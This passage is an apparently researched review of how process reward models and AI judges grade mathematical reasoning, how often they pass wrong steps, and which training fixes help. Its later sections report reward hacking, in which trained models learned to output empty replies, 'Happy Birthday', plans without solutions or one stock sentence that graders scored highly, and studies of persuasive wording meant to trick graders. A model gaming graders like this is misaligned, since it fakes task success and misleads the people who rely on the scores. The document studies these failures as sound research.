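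Consistency is also different from fluency. Checking that each step is consistent with the earlier ones is part of checking the logic, and it catches many errors, but it misses an error that is consistent with the rest of the solution. The student's claim of equivalence is consistent with the factorised quadratic before it and the conclusion after it, in both the plain and the polished versions.

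### Confident words and extra length

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested whether confident wording raises PRM scores. They took 4,687 solutions written by a Llama model, which had also planted errors in about half of the original set, and put a phrase such as "Clearly" or "By definition" before every step.

The effect was small. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.003. Scores rose by more than a tenth of their original value in 6.5% of solutions with Math-Shepherd, 9.5% with a Skywork PRM and 13.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The scores also predicted correctness almost as well as before. For the Qwen PRM, the correlation between score and correctness fell by 0.015, from 0.434.

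The phrases could have raised some scores and lowered others, which the averages would not show. The researchers chose the phrases at random, so some of them must have been out of place. "Without loss of generality" makes no sense before a simple sum, and a PRM might reasonably lower the score for it. A phrase that suits the step might raise the score more than these results suggest.

Adding sentences that restated earlier results had a larger effect. It raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. However, Shihab and colleagues scored each solution by the mean of its step scores, and this can produce a rise by itself. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m restatements with an average score of q, the mean changes by

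m/(k + m) × (q − r).

Suppose a grader catches the student's false claim and scores it 0.10, so that the four steps average 0.75. Adding two restatements that score 0.98 each would raise the average to about 0.83 without changing the false claim's score.

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had the language model DeepSeek-V3 lengthen steps without changing the mathematics, and the longer versions consistently scored higher. They then built a correction for length and tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had to choose the best of 16 solutions. With the correction, the chosen solutions were more than a third shorter on average, and their accuracy rose from 59.5% to 61.7%. If length had been a good guide to quality, correcting for it should have lowered accuracy.

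This conflicts with the results from PRM-BiasBench, where extra words slightly lowered the average score. The scores in that test were close to 1, which could have hidden a preference for length, and the two groups may also have lengthened the steps by different amounts. CoLD considers fluency a comparatively minor influence on PRM scores, but it relies on earlier work for this claim and did not vary fluency separately.

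General reward models, which score answers on many subjects, don't all prefer longer text either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares short and long correct answers to mathematics questions. An older reward model favoured the long answers, while newer ones sometimes overcorrected by penalising them. In *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot*, which is not specifically about mathematics, five of six superficial edits lowered the scores from all three reward models tested. Having a model write a critique before scoring did not make it harder to manipulate.

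### Style and persuasion with AI judges

Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether AI judges give higher scores to proofs with more notation. They measured how densely each QEDBench proof used LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, and correlated this with the judge's score. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.036, which is not statistically significant.

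Even the two positive correlations are weak. Each accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation), which is too little to explain why Llama 4 Maverick passed three-quarters of the bad proofs.

Notation may not be what raises the judges' scores, because Gonzalez and colleagues do not appear to have controlled for the quality of the proofs. They describe the link between notation and scores as independent of correctness, but the analysis they report is a simple correlation between the two. They controlled for the experts' scores only in a separate test of whether judges favour models from their own family. Better proofs might contain more formulas. GPT-5.2 Pro's result is evidence against this explanation, since its scores followed the experts' fairly closely (a correlation of 0.69) but did not rise with the amount of notation. Differences between fields,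 or between the five models that wrote the proofs, could still explain the link.

When Gonzalez and colleagues let judges write an analysis as well as a score, the judges often identified a serious flaw in a proof but still passed the proof or scored it too highly. In these cases, the judges had checked the logic, at least in part, but gave the flaw too little weight.

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 answers, 20 each for mathematics, programming and essays, and rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and with non-native phrasing. Two AI judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all the versions from 1 to 10. The researchers told the judges not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language.

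Every style change lowered essay scores. Informal language had the largest effect, reducing them by 1.90 points with the Llama judge and 1.20 with the Qwen judge. In mathematics and programming, 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant effect. In the other, the Qwen judge took off 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Even if style had no effect, 12 comparisons would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five.

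This resembles the evidence on human markers, but Jadhav and colleagues' mathematics test had little chance of finding an effect of style. The judges gave most answers nearly full marks in every style, and their scores did not correlate with human scores. The algebra was also easy to check, even in an answer that ends "boom x = 4". The researchers kept the content correct throughout, so they could not test whether good writing raises the score of a wrong answer.

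*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasive wording raises the scores of wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six benchmarks, and 14 AI judges scored them from 0 to 5, with and without added wording meant to persuade the grader. The mathematics stayed the same. The added wording raised average scores by up to 8%, though usually by only a few per cent, and sometimes lowered them. For the four judges whose results the paper gives in most detail, scores rose in about 70% of the combinations of judge, benchmark and type of wording. Larger models were not clearly more resistant, and warning the judges helped only partly.

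The flawed solutions scored high even without persuasive wording. On problems from the MATH benchmark, Qwen 2.5 72B gave them an average of 3.48 out of 5, and the most effective wording raised this to 3.59. Some of that credit may be fair, because a solution with one mistake can deserve partial marks, but most of any undeserved credit was there before the persuasive wording was added.

A grader that rejects too many sound steps can still miss most errors. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,000 single steps from PRM800K. Human annotators had labelled 916 of the steps as sound, while GPT-5-mini passed only 838, so the paper describes it as too strict. Together with its accuracy of 79.0%, these counts imply that it rejected 144 of the sound steps and passed 66 of the 84 unsound ones, a false-positive rate of about 79%. Some of the 66 may not contain real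 errors, because the unsound group includes steps that the annotators had labelled neutral.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini where it had been too strict and had it grade the steps again. It rejected about half as many sound steps but, by the same calculation, still passed about 67 of the unsound ones. The feedback made it pass steps more readily but did not help it find the errors.

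### Which explanation fits best?

In mathematics, the evidence suggests that graders accept wrong reasoning more because they fail to check the logic than because they reward polish. Ordinary rewording usually changed scores by a few per cent or less. GPT-4.1 passed more than a third of the solutions with missing steps, and the Skywork PRM deducted only 0.15 on average for a false assumption. Some graders also reward stylistic features, such as length or a string of connectives, but these effects vary between graders and sometimes reverse. Style matters much more in essay marking, where it changed scores by up to 1.90 points out of 10.

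Polish might still help hide errors in wrong steps, even if it makes no difference to correct ones. These experiments would miss that effect. Testing for it would require comparing scores for plain and polished versions of the same wrong steps. Shihab and colleagues came close, since many of their solutions contained errors, but their main results for confident wording combine correct and incorrect solutions.

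The name "fluency detector" is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that clumsier writing would expose the errors. A grader that doesn't test the student's claim about squaring could pass "Squaring doesn't change the answers there" as easily as the version about equivalence and solution sets.

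## What in training causes over-crediting, and can it be trained out?

Researchers blame graders' failure to check logic on four features of training: data with too many correct steps, labels that credit wrong steps when the solution still happens to reach the right answer, example errors that are too easy to spot, and models too weak to do the math themselves. They have proposed a remedy for each, and some clearly lower the false-positive rate, but the best-documented one also makes the grader reject more correct steps.

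### More right steps than wrong ones

Agrawal and colleagues report that 73.1% of the step labels in PRM800K are "correct", although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. The second figure can be much lower because one wrong step is enough to make a solution wrong. Suppose ten students try to solve √(x+6) = x by squaring, factorising and then claiming that squaring is an equivalence. All ten solutions are wrong, but they contain 20 correct steps and only 10 wrong ones.

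OpenAI's data collection made both percentages more extreme. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave their labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, which reached a wrong answer but got a high score from their best PRM at the time, so few of the solutions are right. They also used labels only up to the first wrong step, so a flawed solution could supply many right steps but only one wrong step.

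PRMs usually learn from such labels by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy. If the PRM gives a step the score r, the loss is −log r when the label is "correct" and −log(1 − r) when it is "incorrect". Now take a group of steps that the PRM cannot tell apart, of which a share q are right. The average loss is

−q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r)

and it is smallest when r = q. A PRM that knows nothing about a step should therefore score it 0.73, well above the usual pass mark of 0.5.

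Doubtful steps also get higher scores because right steps outnumber the rest by about 2.7 to 1 in the data. A warning sign must be more than about 2.7 times as common in wrong steps as in right ones to pull the score below 0.5. A sign that is only twice as common gives a score of 0.58, so the step passes. If the data had equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the same sign would give 0.33 and the step would fail.

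This explains a lenient pass mark, but not an inability to distinguish wrong steps from right ones. In the simple case above, raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.73 would undo the effect of the imbalance. There is also reason to doubt that imbalance in PRM800K is the main cause of over-crediting. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passes 69.3% of wrong steps, although Zhang and colleagues trained it on Monte Carlo labels checked by an AI judge, not on PRM800K. When Agrawal and colleagues trained this PRM further with cross-entropy on matched pairs, each with one right and one wrong step, its false-positive rate fell only to 67.3%.

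### Learning from pairs

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose is PRISM, which is unrelated to the judge prompt of the same name. It trains the PRM to compare steps instead of labelling them one at a time. The PRM scores two possible next steps after the same problem and the same earlier steps. If the right one scores r⁺ and the wrong one r⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

averaged over all pairs, where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the right step pulls ahead.

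Suppose a PRM gives 0.85 to the correct remark that −2 fails in the original equation, and 0.80 to the false claim that squaring is an equivalence. Cross-entropy penalizes the 0.80 heavily, pushing it towards 0, while the pairwise loss only widens the 0.05 gap between the two scores. Agrawal and colleagues prefer the pairwise loss because a plausible wrong step shares a lot of sound mathematics with the right one, and penalizing the whole step heavily may teach the PRM to score the sound part too low as well.

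PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers presented later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000 without new human labels. They discarded the pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step above the right one, because they considered these too hard to learn from reliably. They then trained on the rest, from the widest score gap to the narrowest. The table shows the results on PRMBench.

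| Further training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Cross-entropy, with later steps added | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, labelled pairs only | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM (pairwise loss, later steps added, easy pairs first) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The extra pairs helped little under cross-entropy and much more under the pairwise loss, but PRISM also rejects more correct steps than the original PRM. Out of 100 steps of which 20 are wrong, PRISM passes about 9 wrong steps where the original passed 14, and rejects about 10 right steps where the original rejected 3. Total mistakes rise from about 17 to 20. The same method lowered the false-positive rate of another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, from 78.8% to 61.7% over successive rounds of training, while its false-negative rate rose from 4.2% to 13.6%.

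A grader can make this trade without learning anything, by scoring everything lower. The pairwise loss would not penalize this, because it depends only on the difference between two scores, which stays the same if both fall by the same amount. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the two PRMs at a range of pass marks. PRISM had the better combination of error rates, so it separates right steps from wrong ones somewhat better.

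This advantage nearly disappears on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural. On its OlympiadBench problems, PRISM located the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but recognised 72.6% of correct solutions, down from 85.5%. The harmonic mean of these two rates fell from 66.7 to 64.8, but on the easier GSM8K problems it rose from 81.8 to 82.4.

One reason may be that PRISM discards pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step above the right one, so its training leaves out these clear cases of over-crediting.

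### Is a step that comes too early like a plausible error?

For √(x+6) = x, PRISM might take the last line of a correct solution, "so x = 3", and use it as an example of a wrong next step right after the step that squares both sides. The statement is true, and it is a bad next step only because nothing yet supports it.

Training a PRM to reject such steps should help it catch some real faults. AI proofs often skip the hardest part, and a PRM that has learned which work should come next might detect the gap. But the student's claim about squaring is false even though it comes at the right point in the solution, so a PRM that had learned to order steps perfectly could still accept it.

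The PRMBench scores by error type fit this reasoning. PRISM improved most on circular arguments, where the score rose from 55.0 to 66.0. It also gained between four and five points each on redundant steps and missing conditions. All three error types concern what belongs at a given point in the argument. The average across the four soundness categories, which include contradicting an earlier step and using a theorem where it does not apply, stayed at 71.0.

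Some of the added pairs may also be mislabeled. For example, a solver can find the total area of two rectangles by calculating either area first, but PRISM would mark the second calculation as wrong if it came first. Labels like this would train a PRM to reject sound steps, which may explain part of the rise in false negatives.

### Labels that reward a lucky recovery

Monte Carlo labels have a different fault. Zhang and colleagues had a model complete the solution eight times from each step, and labeled the step correct if even one completion reached the right answer.

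A model that continues from the student's false claim that squaring is an equivalence may still test both roots in the original equation, find that −2 fails, and answer 3. If each completion does this with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. The table compares this "at least one of eight" rule with a stricter one.

| Completions that reach the right answer | Labelled correct if 1 of 8 succeeds | Labelled correct if 4 of 8 succeed |
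|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 30% | 94% | 19% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 83% |

If one completion in five recovers from the false claim, the lenient rule has an 83% chance of labelling the claim correct, while the stricter rule would nearly always label it wrong. But a sound step in a hard problem may also lead to the right answer only 20% of the time, and the stricter rule would nearly always label that step wrong too. Because the label depends only on the success rate, no threshold can separate the two cases. When Zhang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, the resulting PRMs got worse, and they recommend the lenient rule to anyone who has to use Monte Carlo labels.

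A shortcut for finding the first error can make over-crediting worse. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), *OmegaPRM* uses fewer completions by doing a binary search, which tests a step in the middle of the solution and then keeps halving the range. If some completions recover from a false step, this kind of search moves past it and places the first error too late.

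*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that solutions with right answers very rarely contained wrong steps on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the reasoning. The judge may have missed some errors, but problem difficulty probably matters more, since the experts who labelled ProcessBench found wrong steps behind right answers far more often in olympiad solutions than in school arithmetic. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still trains a PRM from final answers alone, assuming that a right answer means every step is right, though it acknowledges that this is sometimes false.

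### Three ways of labelling, compared

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from completions, an AI judge and people. The second and third rows of the table use the same 860,000 solutions, labelled from completions in one row and by the judge in the other. The middle columns give results on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. The last column shows how often the solution the PRM picked from eight had the right answer, averaged over seven problem sets.

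| Source of labels | First errors located | Correct solutions recognised | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 4.0% | 95.0% | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 12.1% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 22.3% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 29.8% | 86.3% | 64.9% |

Training on human labels gave the best error detection, with less than a third as much data as training on the AI judge's labels. The PRM trained on the new Monte Carlo data was the worst at recognising correct solutions but the best at choosing right answers, as one would expect from a PRM that predicts success instead of judging steps.

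The two Monte Carlo rows also show that noisy labels do not always make a grader lenient. The Math-Shepherd PRM passes nearly everything, but the other rejects almost half of the correct solutions. This is probably in part because sound steps in hard problems were labeled incorrect when none of the eight completions succeeded.

Using an AI judge to label steps avoids confusing reaching the right answer with reasoning soundly, but the judge is also lenient. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in this experiment, misses many errors, and the PRM trained on its labels missed more than three-quarters of the first errors on Omni-MATH while recognising 95.4% of the correct solutions.

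The difference between label sources is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. ProcessBench has 259 of these from Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels detected the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the rewards used to train reasoning models. Lucky guesses received about as much reward as sound solutions, while solutions with good reasoning and a late slip received little more than thoroughly bad ones.

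### Cleaning up the labels

The simplest fix is to keep a solution only when the Monte Carlo labels and the AI judge's labels agree on where its first error is. Zhang and colleagues kept about 40% of their 860,000 solutions this way. The PRM trained on these was far better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. The judge's labels therefore seem to account for most of the improvement, while requiring agreement reduced the amount of training data needed.

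The published Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on labels that passed the same filter. It detected the error in 56.0% of the 259 solutions from Omni-MATH, twice the rate of the PRM trained on human labels. But it still accepts most of the wrong steps in PRMBench, so cleaner labels made it a much better grader but did not eliminate over-crediting. A wrong step can still pass the filter labeled "correct" if the judge overlooks the error and completions often recover from it.

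Another repair is to measure how much a step changes the chance of success. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. Suppose 70% of completions succeed before the student's false claim and 20% after it. The ratio is about 0.29, so the claim is labelled incorrect, whereas the one-in-eight rule would probably pass it. The method also treats sound steps in hard problems more fairly, because a low success rate counts against a step only if the step lowered it. It still fails on 16/64, where cancelling the sixes makes the right answer more likely.

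### Practice errors that are too easy

A PRM may also miss errors because its training data contained none as subtle as those it has to grade. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing wrong solutions that their PRM had scored highly, and estimated from smaller experiments that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. But all their solutions came from a single model, and a fixed dataset does not cover new kinds of mistakes made by later models.

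*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a second model to produce new errors throughout training. This generator rewrites a correct step from a textbook-style solution. It gains a point if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, gets nothing if the PRM catches the error, and loses a point if the step is still right. The PRM gains a point for each correct verdict and loses one for each mistake. Half of its training steps are original correct ones, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM continues to catch earlier kinds of errors.

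The generator's errors became more plausible during training. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it found the right probability for each of the two cases, 2/6 and 1/6, and its only error was to take their plain average, which gave 1/4. The cases are not equally likely, and weighting them properly gives 2/9.

Juneja and colleagues tested the PRM mainly by using it to guide other models through problems. They report that it raised those models' accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest rival PRM, but a plain average of their printed scores on five sets of mathematics problems gives a gain of about 2.3 points. They also argue that a PRM trained on fixed data becomes harmful as the model it guides gets stronger, because the rival PRM lowered one large model's average to 72.6%. But the five scores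 printed beside that figure average 79.9%, so they are not evidence of harm.

The errors that the new PRM still missed are the ones that matter most here. It accepted a proof that used Jensen's inequality, which requires a concave function, although the function was concave only on part of the relevant range. It also accepted a solution that applied the Alternating Series Test to

∑ (−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n

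where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. The test requires the signs to alternate from each term to the next, and here they come in runs. Like the claim about squaring, both steps use a real theorem without meeting its condition.

The second example also fooled Juneja and colleagues, who comment that the series converges conditionally. It diverges. The run of terms with ⌊√n⌋ = k has 2k + 1 terms of about 1/k each, so every run adds or subtracts about 2 and the partial sums do not converge.

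They suggest that their generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was too weak to invent errors about the conditions of theorems. The automatic check that labels steps as wrong could also be at fault. It compares formulas, numbers, units and conditions by rule. If it misses an error, the generator loses a point even though the error fooled the PRM, and the PRM gains one for accepting it. Training would then reinforce over-crediting.

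### Solutions of an unfamiliar kind

The style of a solution can also differ from what a PRM was trained on. Reasoning models write long solutions that include trial attempts, expressions of doubt and backtracking, whereas most PRMs were trained on short solutions that go straight to the answer. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested PRMs with seven language models. The PRMs improved the results of ordinary math models, but failed to help reasoning models and sometimes made their results worse.

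To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues separated the internal activity of a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM into features that each respond to a particular kind of input. Of the features they linked to reasoning, 80% responded to formatting, such as spaces, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than to mathematics. Changing the format therefore probably disturbs the scores, although a feature can be active without affecting the score much. The experiment also measured whether PRMs help, and a PRM can fail to help either because it rejects sound steps or because it passes wrong ones.

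Unfamiliar subjects may be less of a problem than unfamiliar forms. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that PRMs trained on mathematics did about as well on programming as PRMs made for programming, and that PRMs tend to choose solutions with similar underlying patterns.

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether scoring steps is worthwhile outside mathematics. They compared process and outcome reward models on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and medicine, and built each type as a classifier and as a generative model that writes out its checks. In mathematics, the process classifier beat the outcome classifier. Across the 14 fields, the two classifiers were about equal, the generative process model did poorly, and the generative outcome model did best.

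Solution length explains part of this. If a PRM rejects 5% of correct steps and one rejection fails the whole solution, a correct solution passes 60% of the time if it has 10 steps but only 21% if it has 30. An outcome model scores each solution only once, so its errors don't accumulate this way.

PRMs also did badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. Lee and colleagues treat these solutions as recoveries, so they count it as a mistake when a PRM rejects one. But these solutions also include ones like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which a PRM should reject. The results are therefore good evidence about how well PRMs choose right answers, but much weaker evidence about how well they judge reasoning.

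They used a language model to label the steps for the 14 fields because specialists in law or medicine are expensive. To see how much bad labels matter, they flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K at random. The process classifier got much worse, while the generative process model held up well. But real labelling errors are probably more harmful than random ones. If the labelling model regularly passes one kind of plausible error, the PRM will learn to pass it too.

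In the same experiment, filtering unexpectedly left the process model training mostly on short solutions, though it later had to grade long ones. The researchers kept a written check for training only if its verdicts matched the labels. For the process model, every verdict up to the first error had to match, which removed many of the longer solutions. The generative process model helped less in fields where training and test solutions differed more in length.

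### Can a grader check what it cannot solve?

Better labels will not help a model that cannot follow the mathematics. The most direct test would compare one grader's accuracy on problems it can solve with its accuracy on similar problems it can't. Error-finding benchmarks give less direct evidence. On Hard2Verify, graders that were better at solving hard problems tended to rank higher. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B located the first error in 62.8% of flawed GSM8K solutions and 36.6% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, though solutions to harder problems may also contain subtler errors.

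Training a model to solve mathematics problems does not necessarily make it a better grader. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version of the same model specialised in mathematics, located 49.8% of the errors on GSM8K and 19.0% on Omni-MATH, while recognising about 96% of the correct solutions on both. It had apparently become more lenient. QwQ-32B-Preview, which is less than half the size but reasons at length before answering, located 55.7% of the errors on Omni-MATH but wrongly faulted almost a third of the correct solutions there.

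### Graders that reason before they score

This suggests giving the grader time to check each step before judging it. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and a short program to test it, runs the program and reads the output before giving a verdict. It can repeat this process several times and average the results. For the student's claim about squaring, a program could solve √(x+6) = x and x + 6 = x² separately and print {3} and {−2, 3}, showing that the two equations have different solutions. Programs are less useful for general claims, because they can find a counterexample but can rarely show that none exists.

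Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM on only 23,000 examples, after discarding about half of the candidates because an AI judge disagreed with some of their labels. With repeated verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter version outperformed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on ProcessBench.

Results on PRMBench are less favourable. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning, catches most of the wrong steps but also rejects almost half of the right ones. ThinkPRM-7B writes out its reasoning too, but it accepts slightly more wrong steps and rejects slightly more right ones than PRISM, which writes nothing. Writing out the reasoning therefore does not by itself make a small model a reliable grader. Narrow training can nearly eliminate one particular fault, though, as the fine-tuned grader SmartRM shows.

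Much stronger models can lower both error rates together. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 passed far fewer wrong steps than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and rejected fewer right ones. But GPT-5 differs from the PRM in its general ability, its training and how much it reasons before giving a verdict, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

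## What happens when a model is optimised against such a grader?

People mostly use step-level graders to pick the best of a model's solutions or to train the model to write better ones. Both uses favour whatever scores highly, including wrong solutions that the grader passes. When a grader only picks solutions, its false positives limit accuracy. Training can do more damage, because the model may learn to write the kind of wrong solution that the grader passes.

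### The limit on picking the best solution

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem and the grader picks one. Suppose the grader only passes or fails each solution, and picks at random among those that pass. Let p be the chance that a solution is right and α the false-positive rate, here for whole solutions. If the grader passes every right solution, then a share p of all solutions are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)α are wrong and pass. When N is large, at least one solution will almost certainly pass, so the chance that the chosen one is right tends to

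p / (p + (1 − p)α).

For a model that is right 20% of the time, this limit is about 38% if α is 0.4 and about 71% if α is 0.1. Generating more solutions cannot raise it, because the additional solutions that pass include right and wrong ones in the same proportion. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out this limit for programs checked by tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They also note that a wrong answer can be worse than none, and when they accounted for this, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

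Agrawal and colleagues derive the same limit and conclude that false negatives merely slow the search. But their proof assumes that α is zero. If the grader also rejects a share β of the right solutions, the limit becomes

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α).

The limit equals 1 for any β below 1 when α is zero. If α is above zero, increasing β lowers the limit, because correct solutions make up a smaller share of those that pass.

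*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for any number of solutions. It counts the case where none passes as a failure. The table shows the formula's results for a model that is right 20% of the time.

| Grader | 1 solution | 4 solutions | 16 solutions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4, β = 0 | 20% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| α = 0.1, β = 0 | 20% | 52% | 71% | 71% |
| α = 0.1, β = 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 53% | 56% |
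| α = 0, β = 0.5 | 10% | 34% | 81% | 100% |

With 16 solutions, at least one is right 97% of the time, so most failures in the first three rows come from the grader, not the model.

The limit depends on the two error rates only through the ratio α/(1 − β). This matters for harsh graders such as GenPRM-7B, which rejects almost half of the correct steps on PRMBench. If its error rates there also held for whole solutions, its limit would be 33%, whereas ignoring the false negatives would put it at 49%. On the same assumption, the limit would be 26% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 32% for the version retrained with PRISM.

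Real problems differ in difficulty, and the limit is much lower for hard ones. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a grader with an α of 0.1 and no false negatives can raise that to just 9%. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem in a sample from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

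Adding more judges may not help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were passed by at least six of the eight AI judges that Iyengar examined. A majority vote lowers the limit if it increases false passes by a larger factor than true passes, which happened on MATH-500 but not on a set of science questions.

Most PRMs give scores instead of pass/fail verdicts, and the highest-scoring solution is usually selected. As the number of sampled solutions, N, grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest scores. This limit can be higher than the limit for a pass/fail grader, but it can also be lower if the grader gives its highest scores to plausible errors.

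### Why training magnifies over-scored steps

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write what scores well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues use the standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/c)

where r is the step's score and c sets the strength of the penalty. Because the score is in the exponent, a small difference in scores can produce a large difference in behaviour.

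Suppose a model solving √(x+6) = x checks both candidate roots properly 90% of the time, and 10% of the time falsely claims that squaring both sides gives an equivalent equation. A PRM scores the check 0.85 and the false claim 0.95. With a penalty of c = 0.1, training would raise the false claim's share from 10% to 23%. With a weaker penalty of c = 0.02, it would rise to 94%. If the PRM had scored the claim 0.75, the same weak penalty would have cut its share to less than 0.1%. The outcome depends on which step scores higher and by how much, so training can make a wrong step rarer even when the PRM scores it fairly high, as long as the right step scores higher.

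Real training only approximates this formula, but it also tends to concentrate on over-scored steps. A false-positive rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide, because training replaces the wrong solutions it was measured on with ones that the grader is more likely to pass.

### Two runs with no other reward

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training made it more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average.

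A model optimised against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Its average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the competition's 30 problems a year.

With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the grader, the model's score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. Its entire answer to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM learned to find wrong steps, not to judge whether a solution makes progress, so it didn't penalise a sentence that contains no mathematics and therefore no mistake.

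The small model could solve almost none of these problems before training, so even a perfect grader would have had few correct solutions to reward. The runs are therefore little evidence of what happens when training a model that often succeeds. They do show that ordinary training can raise a PRM's score almost to its maximum without improving the mathematics, as the optimised strings of connectives also did.

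### How much of the gain was style?

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork PRM had rewarded by rewording the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained model's scored 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the trained model's score to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style.

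They call the remaining 57% the content component, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems had hardly moved. Rewording keeps the number of steps, the choice of method and the stated conclusion, and a PRM can overrate any of these in a wrong solution. The reworded text is also fluent, so some of the style the PRM favoured may have survived.

The 43% could also be too high. The comparison didn't include reworded solutions from the untrained model, which would show how much rewording lowers scores in general. Rewording hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions in PRM-BiasBench, but that test used a larger Skywork PRM.

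The 0.169 figure is rough, but it is far larger than the effect of any style change in the edited solutions. During training, the model apparently learned writing habits that the PRM scores too highly and that ordinary solutions seldom contain. Style can therefore appear to have little effect on a PRM's scores in a test on ordinary text and still raise them substantially during training.

### How the scoring rule changes the exploit

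Cheng and colleagues trained stronger models on about 8,000 easier competition problems, with rewards from a PRM trained on PRM800K. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 39.5% on five problem sets before training. What it learned depended on how they combined the step scores.

The process reward model (PRM) gives positive scores to steps it classifies as correct and negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. Training on the sum of these scores collapsed after 25 training steps, and by training step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. Sentences that planned a solution nearly always scored well, while the working that followed risked a negative score, so the model learned to write plans without solving the problem.

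With the minimum instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3%. But at about step 270, the PRM's scores rose while accuracy dropped sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step without access to what comes next, so its scores could not reflect that no solution followed.

The table sets these results beside the two runs by Tiwari and colleagues.

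| Rule for combining scores | What the model learned to write | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Plans without solutions | Cheng and colleagues |
| Minimum | Empty or irrelevant replies | Cheng and colleagues |
| Minimum | One introductory sentence | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Last step | Elaborate wrong solutions | Tiwari and colleagues |

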